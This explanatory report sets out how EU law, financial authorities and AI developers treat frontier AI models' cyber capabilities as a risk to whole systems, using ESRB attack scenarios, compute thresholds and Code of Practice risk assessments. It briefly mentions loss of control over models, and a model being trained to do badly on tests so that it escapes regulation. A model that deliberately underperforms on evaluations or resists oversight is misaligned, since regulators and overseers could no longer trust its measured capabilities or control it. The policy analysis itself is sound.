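# Frontier AI capabilities as risks to whole systems rather than product faults

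## What systemic risk and product fault mean

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), systemic risk is the danger that the use of a highly capable model will impair a whole system, such as payments or public health, and not only the people or firms first hit. It is usually contrasted with a product fault, which is a defect in design, manufacture or warnings that makes a product unsafe and that an injured person can trace to a responsible party. A product fault might lead a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine to one user, who takes it and falls ill. An example of systemic risk is that a model could find a flaw in software that thousands of banks use, and an attacker could exploit it at many of them in the same week.

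The user who fell ill can point to one product and one company, and correcting the chatbot protects the next user. The bank attack is harder to describe in those terms. The flaw was in another company's software, a third party carried out the attack, and the people who cannot receive their wages may never have used an AI product or held an account at the first bank to fail. Changing the model afterwards does not restore payments. It is also unclear whether anything was wrong with the model, since a tool that writes good code must also recognise bad code. A model that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen raises the same difficulty, though the system at risk is hospitals rather than banks.

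The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the European Union body that oversees the financial system as a whole, took up the bank case in the summer of 2026. Its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) says that recent models can find flaws in the operating systems and software that almost all organisations run. A longer ESRB analysis, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), adds that developers first trained these models to write high-quality code, not to look for weaknesses in it. The analysis also describes three scenarios of how attacks might escalate. The ESRB calls them hypothetical and does not estimate their likelihood, so the bank case is a warning about what the models make possible rather than an account of an actual bank failure.

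### Frontier models, misuse and uplift

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a letter, translate a contract and write a computer program, and that other companies can build it into their products. The ESRB uses "frontier model" more narrowly, for advanced general-purpose models that can materially affect cyber attack or defence. A model that led the field in biology but was mediocre at computer security would not qualify.

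Misuse is use for something other than the intended purpose, whether or not it is malicious. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as any unintended use of an AI system that could result from foreseeable human behaviour. Someone who treats a homework assistant as a doctor misuses it in this sense. The bank attacker misuses a model deliberately, and most of the argument about systemic risk concerns people who do this.

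Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools otherwise available. For example, a model provides uplift if it enables a novice to complete a laboratory procedure that they could not complete with a search engine. An expert who already knew the procedure would gain little, perhaps only some time. Uplift therefore depends on the person and the task. Whether it leads to widespread damage depends on other factors too. In a cyberattack, these include how many organisations rely on the targeted software and how quickly they can repair it.

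### From single banks to the whole system

The practice of supervising a system separately from its parts comes from banking. As early as 1979, central bankers distinguished a "macro-prudential" view of the market as a whole from the "micro-prudential" supervision of single banks. Most supervisors still examined banks one at a time, assuming that a system of sound banks is a sound system. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 disproved that assumption.

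Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues (2009) explained what had gone wrong in *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*. Steps that banks take to make themselves safer can, in a crisis, make the system less safe. A bank that holds an asset whose value has become doubtful is prudent to sell it. But if hundreds of banks hold the same asset and all sell, the price collapses, every holder books a loss, and the losses force further sales. A supervisor looking at any one bank would have found no mistake. Brunnermeier and colleagues concluded that governments needed to supervise both individual banks and the system as a whole, and that separate institutions should do so because the two tasks require different expertise.

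In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, asked for guidance on which financial institutions and markets matter to the whole system. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), three bodies that advise governments and central banks on finance, responded that October with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments*. It defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could have serious consequences for the real economy, meaning production and jobs outside finance. The definition requires both the disruption and the potential for serious consequences, so a fall in share prices that makes millions of households poorer is not a systemic event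 unless it also interrupts a financial service such as lending.

The definition centres on the externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who took no part in it. Factory smoke is the textbook example. The IMF, BIS and FSB observed that every financial institution has reason to weigh its own risks against its own returns, but no comparable reason to weigh what its failure would do to everyone else. Similarly, a bank that postpones a software update considers the loss it might suffer but not the loss to the businesses whose payments pass through it.

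The three bodies proposed judging a component's importance by its size, whether others could replace it, and its links with the rest of the system. They acknowledged that this takes a good deal of judgement and that no sharp line separates systemic from non-systemic institutions. They also noted that clusters of institutions can be "individually small but collectively significant" if they fall into distress at the same time. In 2009 such institutions typically shared a type of loan or a source of funding. Thousands of small banks that run the same software are in a comparable position, although none would appear on a list of banks too important to fail.

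EU lawmakers created the ESRB in November 2010 to monitor risk at this level. By 2020 it had recognised cyberattacks as a possible source of systemic risk, and in June 2026 its General Board rated systemic cyber risk "severe", up from "elevated" in March, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The ESRB also distinguishes *systematic* from *systemic* risk. A risk is systematic when it rises for many institutions that attackers hit independently, and it becomes systemic when the financial system as a whole stops working properly. If a hundred banks each become more likely to suffer a break-in, they face a systematic risk, even if customers notice nothing.

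### Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which EU lawmakers adopted in June 2024, contains the most influential legal definition of systemic risk from AI (point 65 in its list of terms). In outline, a systemic risk arises from the special abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely. Each clause narrows or widens the definition, which matters because developers of the models concerned have extra legal duties.

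The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Because this standard is relative, a model could fall below it as better models appear, even if it kept all its dangerous skills. The best models of a harmless generation would also meet it. The clause therefore picks out only the leading models. Whether those models pose a danger depends on the rest of the definition. The clause also seems to exclude harms that any older chatbot could cause, which is one reason why bad medical advice to a single user fits the definition poorly.

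Because capability is difficult to measure directly, lawmakers also use the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, to train it. The European Commission may change this threshold, and it may also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

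The impact on the EU market can come from the models' "reach", which broadly means how many businesses and people use them, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Since harm need only be reasonably foreseeable, regulators can treat a risk as systemic before anyone has suffered from it. And because reach is only one of the two routes, a model that its developer shares with a few dozen chosen organisations can still qualify. *Recital 111*, the lawmakers' non-binding explanation of the scheme, available from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, differs slightly from the definition. It treats wide reach as an alternative to high capability, whereas the definition seems to require high capability in every case.

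The last clause requires that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the company that trains a model, through the companies that build it into their products, to the people who use those products. A fault inside the model fits this clause, because every product built on the model would inherit it. The bank attack fits less well, since the damage spreads through the banks' software rather than through products built on the model. Another explanatory passage, Recital 110, removes most of the doubt about what lawmakers had in mind. It lists offensive cyber capabilities and lower barriers to biological weapons among the risks that need attention, and it mentions chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

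Carey (2025), a legal scholar at Stockholm University, doubts in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the definition works. Carey argues that lawmakers adopted the concept late, after ChatGPT had disrupted the drafting of the Act, and that it reflects uncertainty about what these models might do rather than setting a measurable threshold. This leaves the regulated companies to decide much of what counts. Carey does not conclude that governments should leave the models alone, and an open category has some merit, because a closed list from June 2024 might well have missed what worried the ESRB two years later. But a company cannot tell from the definition which of its models' abilities count.

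Carey also contrasts the Act with finance, where, on this account, systemic risk refers to failures that begin inside the financial system. That overstates the difference, since the IMF, BIS and FSB expressly included shocks from outside. A bigger difference is that financial authorities name the system in question and require that one of its services break down, while the AI Act refers to "the society as a whole" and requires no particular breakdown. As Carey points out, the Act grew out of EU product-safety regulation. Because it also covers systemic risk, European law does not keep systemic risk and product faults separate. A single event could also be both, for example if a botched software update halted every bank using it.

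### Two uses of the word "systemic"

Scientists advising governments use the word differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use includes scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable output, such as misleading advice, and the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society and the economy. The report's examples are disruption of labour markets and the erosion of people's ability to make their own choices.

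Neither of the two opening cases is systemic under that scheme. The chatbot's bad advice is a malfunction, and the attack on the banks is malicious use, no matter how many banks fail. Bengio and colleagues note in a footnote that the EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean a risk of large-scale harm.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) shows how broad the EU usage can be. Uuk and colleagues adopted the AI Act's definition, searched the academic literature and drew 13 categories of systemic risk from 86 papers. The risks include cyber warfare and AI making biological weapons more effective, but also discrimination, environmental damage and harm to animals. Uuk and colleagues recorded what other researchers had called systemic without judging whether it was plausible, so the categories are evidence of how people use the word,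 not of how dangerous AI is. They also found that systemic risks from AI tend to build up gradually, but a simultaneous attack on banks or an outbreak from a laboratory would be sudden.

The conflict is largely one of convention. Bengio and colleagues classify a risk by how it comes about, and the EU classifies it by how far it could extend, so a cyberattack can count as malicious use under the first scheme and systemic risk under the second. Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*, is also an author of the 2024 taxonomy. A reader told that cyberattacks "are not a systemic risk" needs to know which scheme the speaker is using, because under the first the label doesn't depend on the size of the danger.

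From here on, this report uses "systemic risk" in the broader sense, which can include deliberate misuse. It keeps one condition from finance, that a system must be at risk of impairment. A large total of harm is not enough by itself. The phrase "systems risk" is sometimes used instead, but it is a description rather than a settled term.

### Four positions

People who accept all these definitions can still disagree about what to do. Financial authorities say attacks can spread through technology that many institutions share, so no bank can protect itself adequately alone. Some AI developers and lawmakers think certain capabilities endanger society as a whole, and that a model with them needs extra safeguards before its public release. Others start from liability law and its tests for a defect, and argue that harm from AI should be traceable to an identifiable failure and a party who answers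 for it. A fourth group thinks the danger depends more on society's defences, such as whether software is patched and hospitals are prepared, than on what any one model can do.

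## Financial authorities' view that attacks can spread through shared technology

Financial authorities worry about frontier models because banks, payment systems and stock exchanges run much of the same technology. A bank can fix a flaw in its own copy of a shared program, but it cannot make other banks do the same. If another company owns the program, the bank must wait for that company to write the fix. The authorities therefore want to manage the danger across the whole system as well as bank by bank.

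Financial authorities raised this concern before the announcement of the models that brought it to public attention. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* that the FSB told the G20 in November 2024 that AI could weaken finance through reliance on outside suppliers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyber risk, and poor models or data. On 7 April 2026, the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws with little human help, and offered it only to selected partners. Its competitor OpenAI soon announced models with broadly similar abilities.

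Adrian and colleagues wrote their paper at the IMF. A month later, four BIS staff members covered much of the same ground in *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026). Both papers give their authors' views, not necessarily those of the IMF or the BIS. The ESRB's analysis of July 2026 gives the fullest account of how a software flaw could become a financial disruption.

### From a software flaw to a financial disruption

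Finding a serious flaw in commercial software used to take skilled people a long time, so such discoveries were fairly rare. Banks built their defences around that rarity. They rank known flaws by severity, likelihood of exploitation and potential damage, and fix the worst first. The ESRB expects frontier models to disrupt this approach by finding serious flaws much faster. Some will be zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in programs that experts had tested for years and believed secure.

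Public records offer some support. Aldasoro and colleagues found that monthly security fixes to the Firefox web browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos. They also found that researchers reported more critical flaws to the US government's database of known vulnerabilities, from about seven a day in 2018 to 2021 to 10 a day in 2022 to 2025 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. The last figure covers only seven weeks, and they caution that the count also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. The count includes only flaws that defenders know about, so it does not show that attackers are finding flaws at the same rate.

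To break into a bank through a software flaw, an attacker must first write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain access, and then adapt it to the target. Defenders have relied on the time this takes. By custom, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, who often has up to 90 days to prepare a patch before the researcher publishes. The publication may describe only a theoretical attack, which gives defenders more time while attackers work out a practical one. According to the ESRB, frontier models can reportedly do in well under a day what used to take attackers weeks.

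A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the program before and after the correction to see which lines changed and therefore where the flaw is. The ESRB says current models already do this quickly and consistently. Suppose a software company releases a patch on Monday morning and a bank needs until Wednesday to test it. If an attacker uses the patch to build a working exploit by Monday evening, the bank is exposed until Wednesday.

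A bank that receives one such patch a month can drop other work to deal with it. If dozens arrive at once, ranking them becomes a bottleneck, because staff must assess each flaw separately for the systems it affects. Postponing patches for minor flaws is also less safe than it used to be, because frontier models can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. Ranking flaws one at a time does not show which combinations are dangerous.

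If the bank saves time by testing patches less, its customers could lose access to their accounts even though no attacker has broken in, because a patch that works on one system can crash another. The ESRB expects frequent, hurried patching to cause more outages in critical services. It cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, which by some estimates cost the largest US companies more than $5 billion, as an example of what a fault in widely used software can do. Regulators require financial firms to test changes because of this risk, but testing slows the firms' defence.

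All of this could happen at a single bank, but it becomes a concern for the financial system because of common dependencies, which are software, cloud services or suppliers that many institutions rely on at once. Adrian and colleagues distinguish between institutions running the same program, where one flaw exposes all of them, and institutions buying a service from the same supplier, where a failure at the supplier interrupts all of them. In an emergency, a bank with its own copy of a program can patch or disconnect it, whereas a bank that rents a cloud service may be able to do little except wait.

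Supervisors do not have a full map of these dependencies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial institutions to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but some institutions are exempt. The ESRB adds that the registers may miss the suppliers' own suppliers, as well as small pieces of open-source code inside larger products. A flaw in one of those pieces could therefore cause many institutions to fail together, even though no supervisor had listed the code as important. How far the failure spreads would depend largely on how many institutions use the code.

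Lost confidence can spread the damage to institutions that were not attacked. Customers who cannot tell which banks are secure may withdraw money from sound ones, which can leave even a bank with good loans short of cash. The ESRB thinks repeated disruptions could create this impression of fragility even if each one is brief. Adrian and colleagues describe damage spreading through markets in a similar way, through scarce funding and forced sales of assets. They expect both to happen faster than authorities are used to, and they want central banks to include cyberattacks in their plans for providing emergency cash.

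Some steps have more evidence behind them than others. Engineers can test whether a model finds flaws or turns a patch into an exploit, but the authorities can't test in advance whether depositors will panic after a third outage in a month, so they reason from earlier crises and from how banks are connected. One step also does not have to lead to the next. A bank that could test and install patches within hours would remove much of its own risk, so the authorities devote much of their analysis to what prevents banks from doing this.

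### How separate attacks become a systemic risk

The ESRB distinguishes systematic risk, in which attacks on separate institutions increase, from systemic risk, a later stage in which the system as a whole is impaired. Most cyber incidents in finance have so far stayed local. The ESRB attributes this partly to attacks rarely succeeding or overlapping, and partly to the time and skill needed to coordinate an advanced attack on many targets. Frontier models could weaken all of these protections, even if no one intends to bring down the system.

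The ESRB describes two ways to get from one stage to the other. Disruptions that would each be manageable alone may become too frequent for the system to absorb, or a single attack may hit something that is hard to replace. If ten small banks close for a day, most of their customers can wait or pay in another way, but there may be no other way to pay if the system through which all banks settle their debts to each other stops. The ESRB therefore singles out financial market infrastructures, such as payment, clearing and settlement systems, as especially vulnerable.

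Supervisors can use the distinction between systematic and systemic risk to decide what to watch, by counting incidents and looking for overlaps, but it includes no threshold for how many attacks would turn a systematic risk into a systemic one. An outage at one bank might be harmless on a quiet day but serious in a week when markets are already falling.

### The ESRB's three scenarios

The ESRB presents three hypothetical scenarios in order of severity. It assigns them no probabilities, and they need not occur in sequence.

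In the mildest scenario, criminal groups use frontier models to rob or extort smaller institutions: small and medium-sized banks, investment firms and other non-bank lenders, and companies that hold cryptocurrency. Several crypto companies go bankrupt. Most banks suffer only minor losses, but one loses so much that the authorities have to wind it up or restructure it. Customers of small banks then move their deposits to larger ones, and rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which have to pay more to borrow. The attackers are only loosely connected and have no common plan. The harm spreads because customers and investors judge every small bank by what happened to a few.

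The second scenario involves espionage. A few powerful states keep the best models for their intelligence agencies, which gain lasting access to most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months. The banks notice anomalies but mostly dismiss them as noise. Several central banks detect more sophisticated attacks but remain convinced that nobody has compromised them. Over the following years, foreign competitors use the stolen information to win business from EU banks. Attackers reach larger institutions than in the first scenario, but payments continue and no bank closes. This would be a serious loss but probably not a systemic event under the 2009 definition from the IMF, BIS and FSB, which requires a disruption to financial services.

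Only the third scenario ends in disruption of the whole system. A hostile state obtains a working copy of a frontier model and uses it to get into payment and settlement systems. Western intelligence agencies know about the model but expect the state to use it against defence companies, energy suppliers and water plants. When the attackers fear that others will soon obtain the model, they strike early, spread false information to frighten the public, and leak the model to criminals and activists, who join in. The payment and settlement systems' backup arrangements cannot cope.

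For this to happen, the state must acquire the model, the intelligence agencies must misread the state's intentions, the intruders must remain undetected in several well-defended systems, and the backups must fail. The scenario can help identify the weakest of these defences, but it provides little evidence of how likely they are to fail together. A reader who remembers only the ending might mistake it for a forecast.

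All three of the ESRB's scenarios assume that EU institutions lack adequate access to the frontier models that attackers use. That assumption had some basis in July 2026, since Anthropic had by then withdrawn its latest models from EU institutions, citing US export controls. It also affects the results a great deal, because the outcome could be quite different if European defenders had the models too. By November, euro area banks generally had strong cyber defences but unequal access to frontier models, according to a European Central Bank (ECB) analysis summarised in *ЕЦБ предупреди за опасни кибератаки с ИИ*, a Bulgarian news report from Vesti.bg.

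### Scale rather than new kinds of attack

Adrian and colleagues argue that the main concern for financial stability is the scale at which attackers can work, more than any new type of attack. Criminals already exploited software flaws, stole passwords and moved through bank networks before frontier models existed. A model lets them search more programs for flaws in less time and attack more institutions before the first victim has warned the others. It may also make obscure targets worth attacking, such as old systems written in programming languages few people still know.

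If this is right, familiar defences remain useful, but institutions need more of them and need to act faster. Adrian and colleagues recommend assuming that some attackers will get in and limiting what they can reach. A bank can divide its network into sections and require fresh authorisation to move between them, so that someone who breaks into the marketing department's computers cannot use them to send payments. According to figures Adrian and colleagues cite from CrowdStrike, which sells security services, attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their point of entry to other parts of a network, considerably less than a year earlier. The figure does not isolate the effect of AI, but it indicates how little time a human response team may have.

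They also say the effects differ between countries. Banks in poorer countries run the same global software as banks in rich ones, but often have fewer specialists and patch more slowly. Many also buy custom-made financial programs from small local vendors. These programs take longer to repair, but AI may be less effective against them, and a flaw in one is unlikely to affect many institutions because few others use it. Standardisation lets banks repair software quickly, but it also lets attackers reuse an exploit. Adrian and colleagues do not recommend giving up standardisation, and focus on identifying the suppliers whose failure would affect the most institutions and checking whether anyone could replace them.

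Much of the evidence about what frontier models can do comes from the companies that sell them. The IMF paper's case study of Mythos relies largely on documents published by Anthropic, including the claim that the model found thousands of serious zero-days across all major operating systems and browsers. The paper has one independent source, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI confirmed that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without human help, but a simulation is easier to study than a working bank with staff watching for intruders.

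Adrian and colleagues themselves warn that supervisors who rely too heavily on test scores or developers' assurances may underestimate a model, partly because the best models now score close to the maximum on some tests. Supervisors could also overestimate a model, since a developer may gain customers and influence if people believe its model is exceptionally powerful. The ESRB acknowledges that data on how the models perform in real conditions are limited, though it considers the available evidence broadly consistent. These uncertainties mostly affect the first steps of the authorities' argument. Banks share software, and a failure at a common supplier can stop many of them, regardless of what Anthropic published.

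### Access, computing power and incentives

Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS are more cautious about the direction of the change. They say the medium-term effect on systemic cyber risk depends on who has access to the most advanced tools, who has the computing power to run them, and what each side stands to gain. The risk could fall if defenders get the tools first and have a reason to use them. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore recommend, as an initial safeguard, that financial firms, central banks and security agencies work together to get frontier models to defenders before attackers have them.

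Financial authorities explain that AI is well suited to cyberattacks because an attack follows a known sequence, and after each attempt the target returns something a model can read, such as an error message, which helps it choose the next attempt. A defender can use the same feedback to find and repair weaknesses. But a defender must protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. A tool that reduces the effort for both sides by the same proportion could therefore still help the attacker more.

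Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a complete attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text and code that a model processes. This would cost roughly $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos, about a fifth of that on several other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest models. These estimates cover only the price of computation and don't show that a $50 attack would work. In the British tests that Aldasoro and colleagues cite, Mythos and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, took over a whole simulated network in some attempts, but they report no such result for the cheapest models.

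A firm that finds a flaw in a shared program and reports it protects everyone who uses the program, but it pays for the whole search. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore expect firms to search and report too little, much as a bank that postpones an update ignores the loss to businesses that depend on the bank. They conclude that authorities should organise joint searches for flaws and help institutions share what they find. This reason for public action depends less on how capable the latest model is than any other in the three papers, because firms would still have too little incentive to search if models stopped improving.

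Small banks face a further difficulty because, according to the ESRB, some defence costs, such as software licences and specialist staff, do not shrink with the bank's size. A bank with a hundred employees may need many of the same tools as a bank with ten thousand. Joint defence programmes could spread the cost, and the ESRB suggests extending existing ones to cover frontier models.

The ESRB expects defenders to benefit more than attackers from AI in the long run, as it says they did from earlier changes in technology. It sees the danger mainly in the short to medium term, when many old flaws remain undiscovered and defenders still have to test each repair. dpa-AFX's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI* reports that the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, made a similar point in November 2026. He said AI could shift the balance towards attackers "at least in the short term",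 because financial institutions may face higher costs and more restrictions when they use it for defence.

The sixfold rise in Firefox fixes is compatible with either outcome. If programmers are working through a limited stock of old mistakes, fixes should eventually decline and the browser become safer. If each new model finds flaws that the previous one missed, the number of fixes may stay high. Aldasoro and colleagues leave the question open. The ESRB does not say how long the attackers' advantage would last, so its long-term optimism is hard to test and of limited use to a bank deciding how much to spend next year.

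### The Federal Reserve's survey of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the concern had spread beyond the authorities' own staff. For its twice-yearly *Financial Stability Report*, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, asks people in financial markets which risks worry them most. In the edition of 13 November, 87 percent named AI, up from 50 percent in the spring, Schroeder (2026) reported for the news agency Reuters in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*. Cyberattacks were one of several reasons they gave. Others included complicated financing arrangements and the possibility that disappointing profits at AI companies would bring down share prices.

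The survey also recorded cyberattacks as a separate answer, which is the better measure for this subject. According to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026), 43 percent of respondents named them, up from 20 percent in the spring. Only 23 people responded, so the 43 percent were ten people, and one different answer would have moved the figure by more than four points. Some may also have been thinking of attacks that involve no AI. Respondents' views of severity may be more informative than the percentages. They judged that cyberattacks and unsustainable public debt could have the gravest consequences, according to Habertürk's Turkish news report *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (2026).

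The *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* chapter of the Federal Reserve's spring report had already noted that a number of respondents continued to say a successful cyberattack could have particularly severe consequences. The main change between the two surveys was in how many people put cyberattacks among their chief concerns. Such surveys measure the fears of well-informed people, who may have been reading the same announcements and official warnings as everyone else, so the change is weak evidence that the danger itself had doubled.

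Worries about AI debt and share prices concern a different systemic risk. By October 2026, companies had issued $680 billion of debt that year for data centres and other advanced computing, about five times the total for all of 2023. Some chip makers and cloud companies also invest in smaller AI firms, which spend the money on the investors' products. If those firms earn too little, they may be unable to pay for the computing they have ordered, lenders could lose money, and investors might sell their shares. Mint reports that the largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms and related businesses.

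None of that requires anyone to exploit a software flaw. It could happen even if every frontier model were harmless, and faster patching would not prevent it. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published the same month, also separates the two, listing cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few suppliers as operational risks and discussing AI companies' debts and share prices as financial ones.

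## Developers' and lawmakers' view that some capabilities endanger society as a whole

While financial authorities start with the system they protect and work back to the models that could disrupt it, AI developers and the lawmakers who regulate them mostly start with the model. They test it for a short list of dangerous abilities, and a model that has any of them needs extra safeguards before release. They see these abilities as a danger to society, not only to customers, because a model that can write one working exploit can write many, and most victims of an epidemic would never have used the model that helped start it.

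### How Article 51 classifies a model

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, a model needs such an assessment if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have high-impact capabilities, so regulators do not have to test every model first. A developer whose model exceeds that threshold must notify the Commission but may argue that the model is an exception.

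A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. A model with half as many parameters trained on the same text would fall below it.

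This calculation does not depend on what the text was about. A model trained mainly on legal documents could need as many operations as one trained mainly on computer code, but only the second would be much use to a hacker. Better training methods also let developers reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. The number of operations, usually called compute, is therefore only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and an even less direct measure of the harm it might cause.

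Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that compute was still the most suitable measure for choosing which models to scrutinize, a more modest use than deciding whether a model is dangerous. Compute tends to rise with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it.

Heim returned to the subject in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), one of six studies by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, published that year. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best proxy for capability available before release, but they find that the link between the two has weakened. Some models now improve their answers by doing more calculation after a user asks a question, and none of that counts as training. Others learn from text that another model generated, which makes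 it unclear which model's operations to count. Erben and colleagues suggest using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. The Commission would have to keep raising it, because more developers can afford 10²⁵ operations each year.

Lawmakers first designed the AI Act around AI systems and the context in which people use them. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, makes the more basic objection that a threshold based only on the number of training operations departs significantly from that design. A bank's customer-service program and a tool for writing exploits could run on the same model, and that number would be the same for both.

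### The JRC studies' alternatives to compute

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest that regulators measure capability directly by giving each model the same tests in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Regulators would combine the results into a weighted score and compare it with the score of a chosen reference model. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of results that accounts for most of the differences between models.

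Suppose there were only two tests, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model scored 70 and 50. Its total would be 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50, or 62. A new model that scored 65 and 60 would total 63, so it would count as having high-impact capabilities even though it did worse on the first test. Hobbhahn and colleagues worked through an example with four tests and more than 30 models. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference but leave the final choice to regulators because it depends on how much risk society will accept.

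A developer could avoid the extra duties by training its model to do badly on the tests, so Hobbhahn and colleagues list precautions against this. They also want regulators to update the tests every six months. That seems prudent, because one test they suggest is a selection from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software repair tasks that OpenAI had said by February 2026 was no longer a good measure of coding ability. A larger limitation is that the score describes general ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that a programming test reveals little about biology, and they do not claim that a high score shows a model is dangerous.

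Two other JRC studies go beyond general ability. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes combining capability tests with safety tests, though it acknowledges that the safety tests are still in development. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* sets out a way to measure how widely people use a model. Its example is bias, which matters more when millions of people rely on the same model. Measuring reach could identify a popular model that treats some applicants unfairly, but it would miss a powerful hacking model that its developer shares with only 40 companies.

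### One model through the Code of Practice

Once the EU's AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk, its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how. Independent experts drafted the code, and signing it is voluntary. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but does not conclusively prove that it does. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which deals with systemic risk.

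Imagine that a company has trained a model with an unusual talent for programming and wants to sell access to it in Europe. It must first identify the risks. The chapter specifies four that every signatory has to consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents (CBRN for short);
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
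- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

The company must also look for other risks of the kinds named in the AI Act's definition. According to the chapter, a risk may be systemic if it could spread faster than anyone can respond, set off a chain of other failures, be hard to reverse, or allow a few people to do disproportionate damage. Financial authorities worry about similar features.

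The company then writes scenarios for each risk. In one, a criminal gang might use the model to find a flaw in a file-transfer program that hospitals and banks share, and steal records from all of them over a weekend. Testers use the scenario to decide what to test, which in this case is whether the model can find such a flaw, write an exploit for it and adapt the exploit to many victims.

Testing must be at least as thorough as the efforts of the people the company is worried about. If a gang would connect the model to hacking tools and let it try a thousand times, the testers have to do the same. They also need a version with as few safeguards as possible, because a model that refuses a task may still be capable of it. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests. Independent outsiders must also test the model unless it is no riskier than one already assessed,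 or the company has searched for qualified testers and found none.

The company next estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It may give figures, such as ranges for the probability and the damage in euros, or it may rate the weekend attack as "unlikely" with "high" impact. This flexibility is understandable because nobody has a long enough record of AI-assisted attacks to calculate a frequency, but it means two companies with identical test results could reach different ratings in good faith.

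To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company compares its findings with tiers it set in advance. The chapter requires the tiers to be measurable and based on capabilities, with at least one beyond what the model can do. For the imagined model, the first tier might be finding flaws in small programs, and the second breaking into well-defended networks without human help. Suppose the model reaches the first tier easily and succeeds at parts of the second. The company must allow a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something and users may find ways to make the model more capable. It decides that the risk of releasing the model as it stands is unacceptable.

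The company may not go ahead until the risk is acceptable. To reduce the risk, it could train the model to refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious use, or give access to vetted customers first. It must also protect the model from theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards. Then it repeats the assessment. If the remaining risk is acceptable, it sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains why, with test results and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The report is normally due by the day the model goes on sale, though a company acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

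After release, the company monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. That could be long after a cyberattack, because attackers are unlikely to disclose which model wrote the exploit.

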